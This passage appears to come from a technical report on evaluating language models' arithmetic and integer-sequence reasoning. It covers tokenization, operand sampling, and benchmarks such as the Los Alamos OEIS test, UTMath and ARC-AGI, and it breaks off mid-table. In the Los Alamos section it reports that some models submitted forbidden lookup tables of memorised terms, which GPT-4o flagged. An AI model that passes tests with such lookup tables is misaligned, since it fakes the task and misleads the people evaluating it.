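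Tool use is harder to control than reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use a calculator, Python or Wolfram Alpha, but they could not check what the companies' systems did before answering, so they treat those scores as upper bounds. A tester who needs to be certain that no tool was used can run an open model on their own machine.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in Bie and colleagues' test when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result. Testing with tools suits someone who wants dependable sums from a finished product, but testing without them better shows whether a model can handle the small calculations that come up during its reasoning.

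### One token or three

Models also differ in how they divide numbers into tokens. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, use 347 + 231 = 578 to explain why this matters. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999. It reads four tokens (347, +, 231 and =) and then has to choose all three digits of 578 in one step. Qwen 2 has a token for each digit. It reads eight tokens and then writes 5, 7 and 8 in three steps, and at each step it can use the digits it has already written.

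A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right in both cases, but the models learn differently. Training penalises a model according to the probability it gave to each correct token. If the model with whole-number tokens answers 579, the penalty doesn't indicate which digit was wrong. The model with digit tokens gets a separate penalty for each digit, so it can learn the first two while still getting the third wrong.

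To find out whether the tokens in the question or those in the answer matter more, Baeumel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition, using every combination of the two. They did this once with the digits of every number reversed and once in the usual order. These are the average exact-match scores of the best versions of each model:

| Tokens in the question | Tokens in the answer | Digits reversed | Usual order |
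|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 0.853 | 0.899 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the answer tokens rather than the question tokens. The reversed-digit scores don't show this by themselves, because the two mixed conditions are almost level and the score drops sharply only when both the question and the answer use whole numbers. The researchers rely more on the pace of training, which was similar for models with the same kind of answer tokens. The scores for digits in the usual order support the conclusion better, because only the two kinds of model that answered in digits reached 100%.

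Other evidence suggests that how numbers are split into tokens can matter a great deal in larger models too. Kreitner and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 117 million parameters on the same tasks. The version with single-digit tokens got 78% of multiplications right, compared with 29% for the version with ordinary multi-digit tokens. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Bie and colleagues found that it added more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. Testing it only on numbers with 6, 9 and 12 digits would therefore overestimate its accuracy at other lengths. Single-digit tokens aren't always better, though. In the same study, the models that used them tended to make more misalignment errors.

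Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 (9%) stated how the models they tested split numbers into tokens, and 83 (69%) compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference. If one model in such a paper beats another at addition, it might reason better, or its tokens might have made addition easier to learn.

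Final accuracy is the right measure for choosing between two products, and correcting it for tokens would be a mistake. The tokens are part of the model, users can't change them, and a wrong total on an invoice is equally wrong whatever caused it. The tokens matter when a researcher wants to explain a difference in accuracy or claim that one model reasons better than another. Even then, the effect may be small. Baeumel and colleagues say they cannot predict its size in full-scale models, and that letting a model write out intermediate results changes what it has to work out at each step.

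Reporting the tokens takes very little effort, even for a closed model. Anthropic offers a tool that counts the tokens in a prompt, and Bie and colleagues used it on numbers of increasing length. The count for Claude Opus 4.1 rose by one for every three digits, which strongly suggests that its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits.

### Drawing the operands

Suppose a tester wants to cover addition of numbers with one to six digits. The obvious method is to pick each number at random between 1 and 999,999, but 900,000 of those numbers have six digits. The alternative is to pick a length first and then a number of that length. For 1,000 numbers, the two methods give roughly the following:

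| Digits | Uniform by value | Uniform by length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 900 | 167 |
| 5 | 90 | 167 |
| 4 | 9 | 167 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 500 |

If a test draws two numbers of up to six digits independently by value, 99% of its questions contain at least one six-digit number. A model that gets every sum right when the longer number has up to four digits, 80% right at five digits and 50% at six would score about 50% on this test. If a second test gives both numbers in a question the same length and uses each length equally often, the model would score (4 × 100 + 80 + 50) / 6, or 88%. Both figures are accurate, so the tester needs to report accuracy at each length as well as the average.

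Drawing numbers by value can also hide an almost complete failure on shorter numbers. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), a model was trained to add numbers of up to 60 digits drawn by value, 90% of which had the full 60 digits. It scored 100% on a test drawn the same way, but 1.4% on a test with balanced lengths.

A model's average score depends on the mix of problem lengths, even when a test covers the short problems thoroughly. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, but on samples of 1,000 to 3,000 for each longer type of problem. Qwen3.5-2B scored 56% overall and 27% on products of two three-digit numbers. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, so a scorer that accepted rough estimates would have passed many of them.

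Drawing numbers by length still leaves the number of carries uneven. About 24% of pairs of two-digit numbers need no carry, compared with about 2% of pairs of six-digit numbers, so a model that is bad at carrying will seem bad at long numbers. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) corrects for this by using equal numbers of examples with zero, one, two and three carries. Dalton also balanced the carries, but found that the number of carries was a poor guide to difficulty. Sums in which a carry ran through every digit were the easiest, at 97% to 100% accuracy, though some of them, such as 9999 + 1, are probably familiar to the model. The hardest, at 66% to 74%, were sums whose digits suggested a long run of carries that didn't happen.

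Short sums often appear in training data as well. Dalton searched the public data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and found 76 of the 98 different two-digit sums in the test, but only one of the 98 four-digit sums (9999 + 1) and none of the six-digit ones. A high score on two-digit addition may therefore depend heavily on recall. Anyone who trains a model on some sums and tests it on others also has to keep mirrored pairs such as 34 + 58 and 58 + 34 on the same side of the split.

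### Settings to fix and report

A tester should settle the following before the first run and publish them with the scores. The examples describe a small test of addition.

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Operation and lengths | Addition of two positive whole numbers, both with 5, 10, 15 or 20 digits |
| Operands | 100 pairs per length, uniform within each length, with the number of carries recorded |
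| Generator | Published code and random seed |
| Prompt | Full wording, with no commas or spaces inside numbers |
| Reasoning | The model's highest setting, a limit of 32,000 tokens, and the average number used |
| Tools | None, and whether the tester could verify this |
| Number tokens | Up to three digits each, grouped from the left |
| Marking | Exact match on the final number, ignoring commas |
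| Unfinished responses | Counted as wrong, with the number at each length |

Publishing the program that generates the problems lets other people repeat the test with new numbers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, the random seed is a setting of this program, so changing the seed is enough to create a new test.

Unfinished responses can change a score more than any choice about marking. Dalton's comparison of answers with and without written reasoning left out every problem on which either response failed to finish. That removed 93 of 384 problems for the final Olmo model, including half of the six-digit ones. With written reasoning, the model got 93% of the remaining problems right, but it would have scored 71% if the excluded problems had counted as wrong.

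An arithmetic test that accompanies a sequence test should use the same operations and number lengths as the sequences. If each term is the sum of the previous two and the terms have reached six digits, the arithmetic test should use six-digit addition under the same reasoning and tool settings. A model that gets 90% of those sums right is unlikely to score much above 90% on the sequence questions, even if it always finds the rule.

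## Choosing among benchmarks of number sequences

Tests of number sequences differ widely in what they require, and most of those written for today's language models give the model the rule instead of requiring it to find one. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 illustrates the main types. An evaluator could show a model these terms and ask for the next one (22), for the kind of sequence (polynomial), or for a formula such as a(n) = a(n−1) + n. Each of these tasks requires the model to find the rule or at least notice some regularity.

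The evaluator could instead describe the sequence as the largest number of pieces a pancake can be cut into with n straight cuts, and ask for a program that computes it. Or the evaluator could provide two programs, one that starts at 1 and adds every whole number from 1 to n, and one that computes n(n + 1)/2 + 1, and ask for a proof that they always agree. Both questions define the sequence, though the model may still have to work out a good way to compute it.

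### Continuing and classifying sequences

*FACT* (Belcak, Kastrati and colleagues, 2022) contains more than 3.6 million sequences for training and testing small models. About 341,000 came from the OEIS. A program generated the rest by building random formulas in several categories, such as polynomial or periodic, with short formulas more common than long ones. *FACT* includes OEIS sequences because the simplest rule is not always the one that people care about. For example, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 continues with 8 in the Fibonacci sequence, but with 9 if the terms count the alkanes (a family of hydrocarbons) by number of carbon atoms.

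FACT has five tasks. These are the best results among the trained models, which learned only from generated sequences:

| Task | What the model does | Measure | OEIS | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Names the categories a sequence belongs to | F1 score, higher is better | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Similarity | Places sequences of the same kind close together | Error, lower is better | 0.267 | 0.270 |
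| Next-part prediction | Judges whether one run of terms continues another | Accuracy | 86.9% | 98.4% |
| Continuation | Predicts the next term | Logarithmic error, lower is better | 0.578 | 0.395 |
| Unmasking | Fills in hidden terms anywhere in the sequence | Error, lower is better | 2.440 | 2.812 |

The models did worse on the OEIS in three of the five tasks. In the other two, their errors were slightly smaller on the OEIS, but these errors depend on the size of the numbers, so they don't reliably show which set was harder. The classification scores are weak. Belcak and colleagues list 0.50 for a dummy classifier, which ignores the terms, and no trained model reached that on the OEIS.

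The continuation score measures how close a prediction is, so a model can do fairly well on it without finding any rule. A logarithmic error of 0.578 means that predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.8, such as answering 178 when the next term is 100. Answering 25 instead of 26 after 2, 5, 10, 17 would get an almost perfect score.

FACT is now mainly of historical interest because its models were small networks and standard statistical methods. *IntSeqBERT*, a later attempt to fill in hidden OEIS terms, notes that FACT's approach could not handle large integers outside a fixed vocabulary, and also found that predicting terms directly remained difficult for a network designed around number theory. FACT's next-part task would still be easy to give to a language model because its yes-or-no answers are trivial to mark, but random guessing would score 50%.

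### Inferring a formula from the terms

*Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences* (d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues, 2022) introduced the practice of training a neural network to find the recurrence behind a sequence. Earlier work on symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of numbers, had mostly looked for formulas that compute each value directly from its position.

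To make each training example, their software built a random formula that could use up to six earlier terms and up to ten operations, such as addition, multiplication or remainders. It picked starting values between −10 and 10 and computed the terms that followed. The network received the terms and had to produce the formula. Training took at least 250 rounds of five million examples each. The researchers trained a second network of similar design to predict the next numbers without giving a formula.

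They then tested both on 10,000 sequences that the OEIS labels "easy". The formula network proposed ten candidates for each sequence, and the software recomputed the known terms with each candidate and kept the one that fitted best. For comparison, the researchers ran two functions from Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program. The table gives the share of sequences for which every predicted term was correct:

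| Method | 15 terms shown, next 1 | 15 terms shown, next 10 | 25 terms shown, next 1 | 25 terms shown, next 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that gives a formula | 33.4% | 19.2% | 34.5% | 21.3% |
| Network that gives numbers | 53.1% | 27.4% | 54.9% | 29.5% |
| Mathematica, linear recurrences | 17.4% | 14.8% | 21.2% | 19.5% |
| Mathematica, non-recurrent formulas | 17.1% | 12.0% | 8.1% | 7.2% |

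Some of the formulas the network found are surprising. One OEIS sequence, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12, 18, 27, gives the largest product of positive whole numbers that add up to n. The network's rule adds the previous term to the term three places back, then subtracts the remainder when the previous term is divided by that earlier term. After 4, 6, 9 this gives 9 + 4 − 1 = 12. The rule is correct for every later term, though it looks nothing like the definition.

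The network that predicted formulas beat the one that predicted numbers on freshly generated sequences, by 78% to 70%, but clearly lost to it on the OEIS. The main reason is probably that many OEIS sequences, such as the primes, have no recurrence that the formula network could write with the operations available. The number network could still predict a nearby term correctly without a recurrence.

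Predicting ten terms was a much stricter test than predicting one. With 15 terms shown, the formula network got the next term right for 33.4% of sequences, but all of the next ten for only 19.2%. More than 40% of the formulas that got the first term right failed on the longer test, which suggests that a single correct term is weak evidence that a model has found the rule. The longer test also narrowed the network's lead over conventional software. With 25 terms shown, Mathematica's search for linear recurrences got all ten right for 19.5% of sequences, less than two percentage points behind the network.

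This design measures inference more cleanly than most, because the networks never trained on the OEIS and so could not have memorised its entries. The networks were also fragile, and the formula network's accuracy fell by more than half when the starting values lay outside its training range. An evaluator can give a language model the same task, but the model has probably been trained on much of the OEIS. Ganeshan found that language models' apparent success on easy OEIS sequences correlated with whether they recognised the sequence.

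### Writing a program from its description

*Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, is a large test of how well language models write programs for OEIS sequences. It uses 1,000 sequences in four groups of 250: the oldest sequences that the OEIS labels "easy", the oldest it labels "hard", and the newest with each label. July 2024 separates the old sequences from the new. The paper's November 2025 version includes results for GPT-5.

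Each prompt gives a sequence's name and any comments from its OEIS entry, but none of its terms. One sequence, for example, consists of the primes p for which a square and a cube, which must be different numbers, lie between p and the next prime. It begins 7, 23, 113, because 8 and 9 lie between 7 and 11, 25 and 27 lie between 23 and 29, and 121 and 125 lie between 113 and 127. The model has to write a Python program that takes n and prints the nth term, using only the standard library.

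The harness runs each program twice, with time limits of 0.5 and 4 seconds, and compares the output with the OEIS. On the primes example, o3 wrote a program that stored and reused the primes it had already found. Llama 405B's program was also correct, but it repeated the same work and ran out of time. The longer limit made little difference overall; it raised o3's average on the newer hard sequences from 26.2 to 29.7.

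A program could also cheat by storing a list of memorised terms and returning the nth. The prompt forbids this, and GPT-4o reads every program to check for such lookup tables. In a first trial, GPT-4o agreed with one of the researchers on 86% of programs. The researchers then added six programs with the human verdicts to GPT-4o's prompt, and agreement rose to 95% on a fresh set. A program that GPT-4o flags scores zero for the whole sequence.

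These are some of the results on the newer sequences with the 4-second limit. "Average" is the mean share of terms that a model's programs got right, and "perfect" is the share of sequences with every tested term right:

| Model | Easy: average | Easy: perfect | Easy: flagged | Hard: average | Hard: perfect | Hard: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.6 | 68.4% | 2.4% | 29.7 | 4.4% | 12.0% |
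| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.3 | 66.0% | 3.2% | 30.3 | 3.2% | 22.0% |
| o3-mini | 70.5 | 64.4% | 2.4% | 32.0 | 2.0% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.2 | 54.8% | 3.2% | 22.0 | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 63.8 | 56.8% | 0.0% | 31.7 | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 28.8% | 8.0% | 12.5 | 1.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 35.4 | 32.8% | 0.0% | 5.8 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

An average of about 30 on the hard sequences is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple program can often compute the first few terms of a hard sequence by trying every possibility. o3 got only 11 of the 250 sequences completely right. Some of them have terms that nobody knows how to compute efficiently, so a perfect score may be impossible for any model.

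Small differences in the flagged column mean little. If GPT-4o disagrees with a human on 5% of programs, it would misjudge about 12 of 250, about twice as many as the six it flagged among o3's programs on the easy sequences. Large differences are more informative, such as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard sequences. GPT-4o flagged 22% of its programs for the newer sequences and 47% for the older ones, perhaps because it had memorised the terms of famous sequences that it could not compute.

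The benchmark tests implementation. The model receives a description that defines the sequence, and has to find an algorithm and code it correctly. This can take mathematical skill, but a model could do it well and still be bad at finding a rule from terms alone. The prompt also leaves out the offset. If the description does not make clear whether the sequence starts at n = 0 or n = 1, a model may write an otherwise correct algorithm whose output is shifted by one place, making almost every term wrong.

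The dividing date no longer guarantees that the newer sequences are unseen. Claude Fable 5's training cutoff is January 2026, after the updated results came out, so its training data may include all 500 newer sequences. O'Malley and colleagues suggest refreshing the set once or twice a year. This should be simple for the easy sequences. The OEIS grows by about a thousand entries a month, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found that 22% of its sequences were labelled easy. At that rate, 250 new easy sequences would appear in about five weeks.

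### GPT-5 Pro's low score

GPT-5 Pro is supposed to be a stronger version of GPT-5, yet it scored lower on both the easy sequences (35.4 against 63.8) and the hard ones (5.8 against 31.7). O'Malley and colleagues do not explain why. The lookup-table rule can't have caused the lower scores, because GPT-4o flagged none of GPT-5 Pro's programs.

The most likely explanation is that many of GPT-5 Pro's responses never produced a program that could run. A model that writes faulty programs usually still gets some terms right. On the easy sequences where each model fell short of a perfect score, GPT-5 got an average of 16% of the terms right and GPT-4o got 15%. GPT-5 Pro got only 4%, so its results were close to all or nothing.

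Suppose GPT-5 Pro's programs were exactly as good as GPT-5's, but some of them went missing. Losing 45% of the responses on easy sequences would lower the average from 63.8 to about 35 and the share of perfect scores from 56.8% to about 31%, close to the reported 35.4 and 32.8%. Matching the results on hard sequences would require losing about 82% of the responses. Timeouts or a token limit could explain the higher loss, since harder questions need longer reasoning. A fault in extracting the code could also have contributed, but it would probably have affected easy and hard sequences more equally.

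This is only a guess, and the number of empty or unfinished responses would show whether it is right. Until someone reports that number, the score should not count as evidence that GPT-5 Pro is worse at programming than GPT-5.

### UTMath and later terms

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also ask for programs in *UTMath*, but mark them more strictly. They began with 23,238 sequences from the OEIS's index of important ones and removed those that were finite or labelled hard, those without a published formula or program, and those that GPT-4o judged too simple to need reasoning. This left 1,053 problems in nine fields of mathematics. GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions to explain technical terms, and people checked that the meaning had not changed.

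Each problem has 68 tests on average, and a program must pass all of them. Most tests use the terms listed in the OEIS, which usually come from the start of the sequence. The researchers also ran published Mathematica code for up to ten seconds, or until it reached n = 1,000,000, and added the last ten terms it produced. A slow program may handle the early terms but run out of time on the late ones. GPT-4o passed 35% of the problems when only the early terms counted and 27% when the late ones counted too.

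The best model, o1-mini, scored 33%. It solved 53% of the number theory problems but only 7% of those in geometry and topology. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score much higher.

The test usually takes place in two steps. The model first works out the mathematics without writing code, and then turns its reasoning into a program. Different models can do the two steps, which helps to show where a weakness lies:

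| Model | Both steps alone | With GPT-4o's reasoning | With GPT-4o's coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.1% | 24.8% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 20.5% | 21.1% | 25.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more from GPT-4o's reasoning, while Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, gained more from GPT-4o's coding. A single score would have made the two look about equally good at mathematics.

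Yang and colleagues argue that testing on late terms reduces the risk of leakage, because these terms seldom appear in training data. This makes it harder for a model to pass by recalling terms, but it could still have memorised the method. Every sequence in UTMath has a formula or program in the OEIS, and a model that translated a good one into Python would also pass the tests on late terms.

### Proving that two programs agree

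Each OEIS-Equiv question contains two complete programs for the same sequence, and the model must prove in Lean that they give the same result for every n. An automated search found one program in each pair, using a small language of arithmetic, conditions and loops. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the other from the OEIS description. Lin and Chen checked that the two agreed on every input from 0 to 200 and on six larger inputs up to 5,001. They then picked 200 pairs at random and wrote a proof for each, so every task is known to be solvable.

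One pair of programs shows how simple the mathematics can be. Let a be n/3 rounded down, and let b be the remainder, so that n = 3a + b. The first program computes a² − a + n, and the second computes a(a + 2) + b. Substituting 3a + b for n turns the first expression into a² + 2a + b, which equals the second. For n = 10, a is 3 and b is 1, and both programs return 16. The proof in Lean needs more care, because the first program switches between natural numbers and integers, which Lean subtracts by different rules.

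The models proved very few of the 200 pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved none, even though it had written half of each pair. GLM-5.2 proved two, MiniMax-M3 proved three, and three smaller models built for Lean proofs proved three in total. Lean's own automatic proof commands proved 21, including 13 that no model proved.

Lin and Chen conclude that writing correct code and reasoning about it are different abilities. That may be true, but their test also requires models to write a formal proof without running Lean, so a model that understands both programs can fail because of one wrong command. The comparison with automatic proofs is also uneven, because they tried 481 one-line scripts on each task and counted it as solved if any worked, while each model had one attempt. Three scripts would have been enough to solve all 21 tasks, but nobody could have known which three in advance.

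The best model scored 30% on OEIS Open, where Adamczewski allowed tools, which suggests that these conditions matter a lot. The models in that test were different and probably stronger, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the tools. Rerunning OEIS-Equiv with access to Lean would help answer this. For now, its scores are best read as a measure of how well models read unfamiliar code and write Lean unaided.

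### Finding patterns outside numbers

The best-known test of finding patterns in something other than numbers is ARC-AGI, devised by the researcher François Chollet. In its first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public. The winning score on its private test rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts the model in interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal, and scores depend heavily on the harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while another uses the model provider's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between steps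 and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes much of the problem to discarded reasoning and cut-off history. ARC Prize reports the two kinds of result separately because the standard harness allows a fairer comparison between models, while the other gives a better idea of what a finished product can do.

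### Matching the benchmark to the ability

The Los Alamos benchmark is a good choice for testing whether a language model can write programs from definitions, if the evaluator replaces the newer sequences with ones published after every model's cutoff. UTMath's late terms are worth adding when efficiency matters, but neither benchmark can replace a test of inference.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a language model can work out a sequence's rule from its terms will probably have to build a test. The design used by d'Ascoli and colleagues is a good starting point. The model is given 15 or 25 terms and has to predict the next ten, with credit only if all ten are right. The sequences should be new, since a language model may recognise those in the OEIS.

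| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it must produce | Ability mainly tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | Terms of a sequence | A category, a judgement or missing terms | Noticing regularities, without necessarily finding the exact rule |
| OEIS test by d'Ascoli and colleagues | The first 15 or 25 terms | A formula or the next terms | Inferring a rule |
| Los Alamos benchmark | A name and comments | A fast Python program | Implementing a stated definition |
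| UTMath | A rewritten description | A program that passes every test, including late terms | Finding and coding an efficient method |
| OEIS-Equiv | Two complete programs | A Lean proof that they agree | Understanding unfamiliar code and writing Lean without feedback |
| OEIS Open | A definition and a conjecture | A Lean proof or disproof | Proving new results with tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Example pairs of grids | The missing grid | Inferring a visual rule |
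| ARC-AGI-3 | An environment without instructions | A series of actions | Exploring, inferring rules and planning |

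## Writing sequence questions that have a defensible answer

The opening terms of a number sequence never determine how it continues, so the test writer has to decide which continuation counts as correct. The usual solution is to accept the one given by the simplest rule. To defend that answer, the writer needs a definition of "simplest" and enough terms to make the intended rule clearly simpler than the alternatives that fit.

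### Any number can come next

Most people would continue 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But 17 also follows from a formula, 2n + 7·C(n, 5), where n starts at 0 and C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose 5 things from n. There is no way to choose 5 things from 4 or fewer, so the second part of the formula stays at 0 for the first five terms:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
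| 2n | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 7·C(n, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 42 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 17 | 54 |

Replacing the 7 with x − 10 makes the sixth term x, for any number x. Belcak and colleagues make the same point about this sequence using polynomials of degree 8, although degree 5 is enough. Showing more terms doesn't remove the problem. The formula 2n + (x − 200)·C(n, 100) gives the first 100 even numbers and then x, again for any x.

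A question writer might reasonably ignore such a contrived formula, but natural rules can also conflict, as the Fibonacci numbers and the alkane counts do after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* (Sun, Liu and Luo, 2019) describes a program that writes questions for students, and gives 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 as an example of one type. The differences are 1, 2, 2 and 4, and from the third onwards each is the product of the two before it, so the next difference is 8 and the intended answer is 19. A student who recognised the primes would answer 13, and marking that wrong would be hard to justify.

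A sequence that fits two rules is a problem for marking only if the rules give different next terms. Sun and colleagues dropped the question 2, 5, 7, 12, 19 because it was meant to need two steps of arithmetic but needed only one. The program had built it from differences (3, 2, 5, 7) in which each number after the second is the sum of the previous two, but the terms themselves follow the same pattern. Both rules give 31, so the answer was sound and only the difficulty rating was wrong.

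### What "simplest" depends on

The standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence. No program can compute this length for every sequence, so researchers have to use a narrower family of rules or an estimate.

The length also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) points out that this amount is as large as an interpreter, a program that runs one language inside the other. This hardly matters for an object that takes millions of bits to describe. In a sequence puzzle, the competing rules may differ by only a few bits, so a change of language can easily change which rule is shortest.

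Suppose one language describes a sequence only by arithmetic on earlier terms, while another also allows naming any entry in the OEIS. The OEIS has about 398,000 entries, so a name takes 19 bits. In the second language, the Fibonacci numbers, the primes and the alkane counts all have descriptions of the same length, so 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 has no single simplest continuation. In the first, the Fibonacci rule is very short and the alkane counts are much harder to describe.

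The objection is correct, so a sequence has a simplest rule only relative to some language or code. A question writer can still reduce the problem by choosing questions where the intended rule is much simpler than the alternatives, so that a modest change in the code would not change the answer.

Hernández-Orallo builds such a margin into a sequence test called C-test ONE. A language model's probabilities determine a complexity score for each rule's description, so ordinary phrases score low and unusual ones score high. A question qualifies only if the simplest rule that fits the terms shown, and every other fitting rule whose score is within a set tolerance of it, give the same continuation. Setting the tolerance at the score of the simplest exception clause excludes rivals such as "the even numbers, but with 17 in sixth place". If a question fails, the software shows more terms and checks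 again.

The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails an earlier version of this test because two rules of about equal length fit it but predict different next letters. "The nth letter n times" continues with c, while "one a, then each letter twice" continues with d. Including the sixth letter in the question would rule out one of them.

For C-test ONE, a language model proposed up to six rival rules at each prefix length, and the software added three standard ones. Each standard rival lists the terms shown and then either repeats the whole prefix, repeats the last term or continues with a constant. Under one of the three models used to measure rule length, the proposed rivals disqualified a prefix in 46 cases, and in 45 of these a standard rival did so too. Because the standard rivals are little more than lists, in most cases the check tests whether the intended rule is clearly shorter than a list of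 the terms. The method can still miss a natural rival that neither the language model nor the question writer thought of.

Of 107 usable sequences, 71, 76 or 80 passed, depending on the code used to measure them. At least nine sequences therefore passed under one code and failed under another. A question writer could check each sequence under two or three codes and keep only those that pass under all of them.

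### A learner that compares rules with lists

Ganeshan made the comparison between a rule and a list exact for one family of rules, in a learning program described in August 2026. The program reads a sequence one term at a time. After each term, it picks whichever description is shorter, a rule that reproduces all the terms so far or a plain list of them. This approach is called minimum description length.

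The rules are recurrences of the form

p₀(n)·a(n) + p₁(n)·a(n+1) + … + pᵣ(n)·a(n+r) = 0,

where each p is a polynomial in n with whole-number coefficients. The order r is how many earlier terms the rule needs to compute the next one, and the degree d is the highest power of n in the polynomials. The Fibonacci numbers satisfy a(n) + a(n+1) − a(n+2) = 0, so r = 2 and d = 0. The factorials satisfy (n+1)·a(n) − a(n+1) = 0, so r = 1 and d = 1. The primes satisfy no recurrence of this kind.

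For each combination of r and d up to a set limit, the known terms give a system of linear equations for the coefficients. The program solves each system exactly, so it does not need a search that might miss a solution.

It then works out the cost of the rule. A whole number k costs 2⌊log₂(k+1)⌋ + 1 bits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and a number that could be negative costs one more bit for its sign. A signed 0 therefore costs 2 bits, a signed 1 or 2 costs 4, and a signed 3, 4, 5 or 6 costs 6. The Fibonacci rule costs 22 bits:

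| Part of the rule | Value | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 2 | 3 |
| Degree | 0 | 1 |
| Coefficients | 1, 1, −1 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| First two terms | 0, 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Total | | 22 |

Writing out a list takes some bits to state how many terms it has, plus bits for each term. The first four Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2) take 5 bits for the count and 14 for the terms. That total of 19 is less than the 22 bits needed for the rule. The first five take 25 bits, so the rule is shorter from the fifth term onwards. At 34 terms, the list takes 759 bits and the rule still takes 22.

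### How many terms a rule needs

Even so, the program does not adopt the Fibonacci rule until it has seen seven terms, because it first needs enough equations to identify the rule. A recurrence has (r+1)(d+1) unknown coefficients. Each equation uses r + 1 consecutive terms, so n terms give n − r equations. Ganeshan requires s more equations than unknowns, with s = 2, as a guard against rules that fit by accident. The number of terms needed is therefore

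(r+1)(d+1) + s + r.

| Sequence | r | d | Terms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | 2 | 0 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| Factorials | 1 | 1 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| n² + 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| A block of seven terms that repeats | 7 | 0 | 8 + 2 + 7 = 17 |

The familiar puzzle 2, 5, 10, 17 shows fewer than half the terms that this standard requires.

The standard requires more terms than uniqueness does. When d = 0, the formula simplifies to 2r + 3, but 2r terms determine the answer if the question writer states that the rule is a constant-coefficient recurrence and gives its maximum order, r. Two sequences with such recurrences that agree on their first 2r terms agree forever, because their difference satisfies a recurrence of order at most 2r and starts with 2r zeros. The other three terms let a solver check the rule.

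Ganeshan tested the bound on 61 well-known sequences. The program found a recurrence for 46 and correctly found none for the other 15, which include the primes. It found the recurrence exactly at the bound for 41 of the 46, and within one term of it for the rest. Among 2,780 OEIS sequences with a recurrence that fitted all of the first 30 terms, the bound was exact for 91.9% of those where the program never changed its rule. The bound was never exact for the 315 where the program changed its rule, because the first rule it found was not the final one.

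This accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the program normally can't identify a rule before it has the required equations. It is more informative that in all 46 cases, the rule's description was already shorter than the list's by the time the program had enough terms to identify the rule, so description length did not delay discovery. The bound depends on r and d, so it helps a question writer, who knows the rule, but not someone trying to solve the question.

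Larger terms don't help the program find the rule sooner. They add many bits to the list, but they also add bits to the rule, which has to include its own starting terms. When Ganeshan multiplied the Fibonacci numbers by a trillion, the number of bits needed to encode the 34-term list rose from 759 to 3,377, and the number for the rule rose from 22 to 98. The ratio between them was unchanged, and the program still needed seven terms. Large numbers can make a question harder for a language model because the arithmetic is harder, but they provide no extra evidence about the rule.

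### Deceptive prefixes

A deceptive prefix is a set of opening terms that fit a simpler rule than the one that governs the whole sequence. Ganeshan constructs an example by repeating the block 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0:

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, …

The first seven terms simply alternate, and the eighth breaks the pattern. Under the code above, the program goes through these stages:

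| Terms seen | Best rule | Cost of rule | Cost of list |
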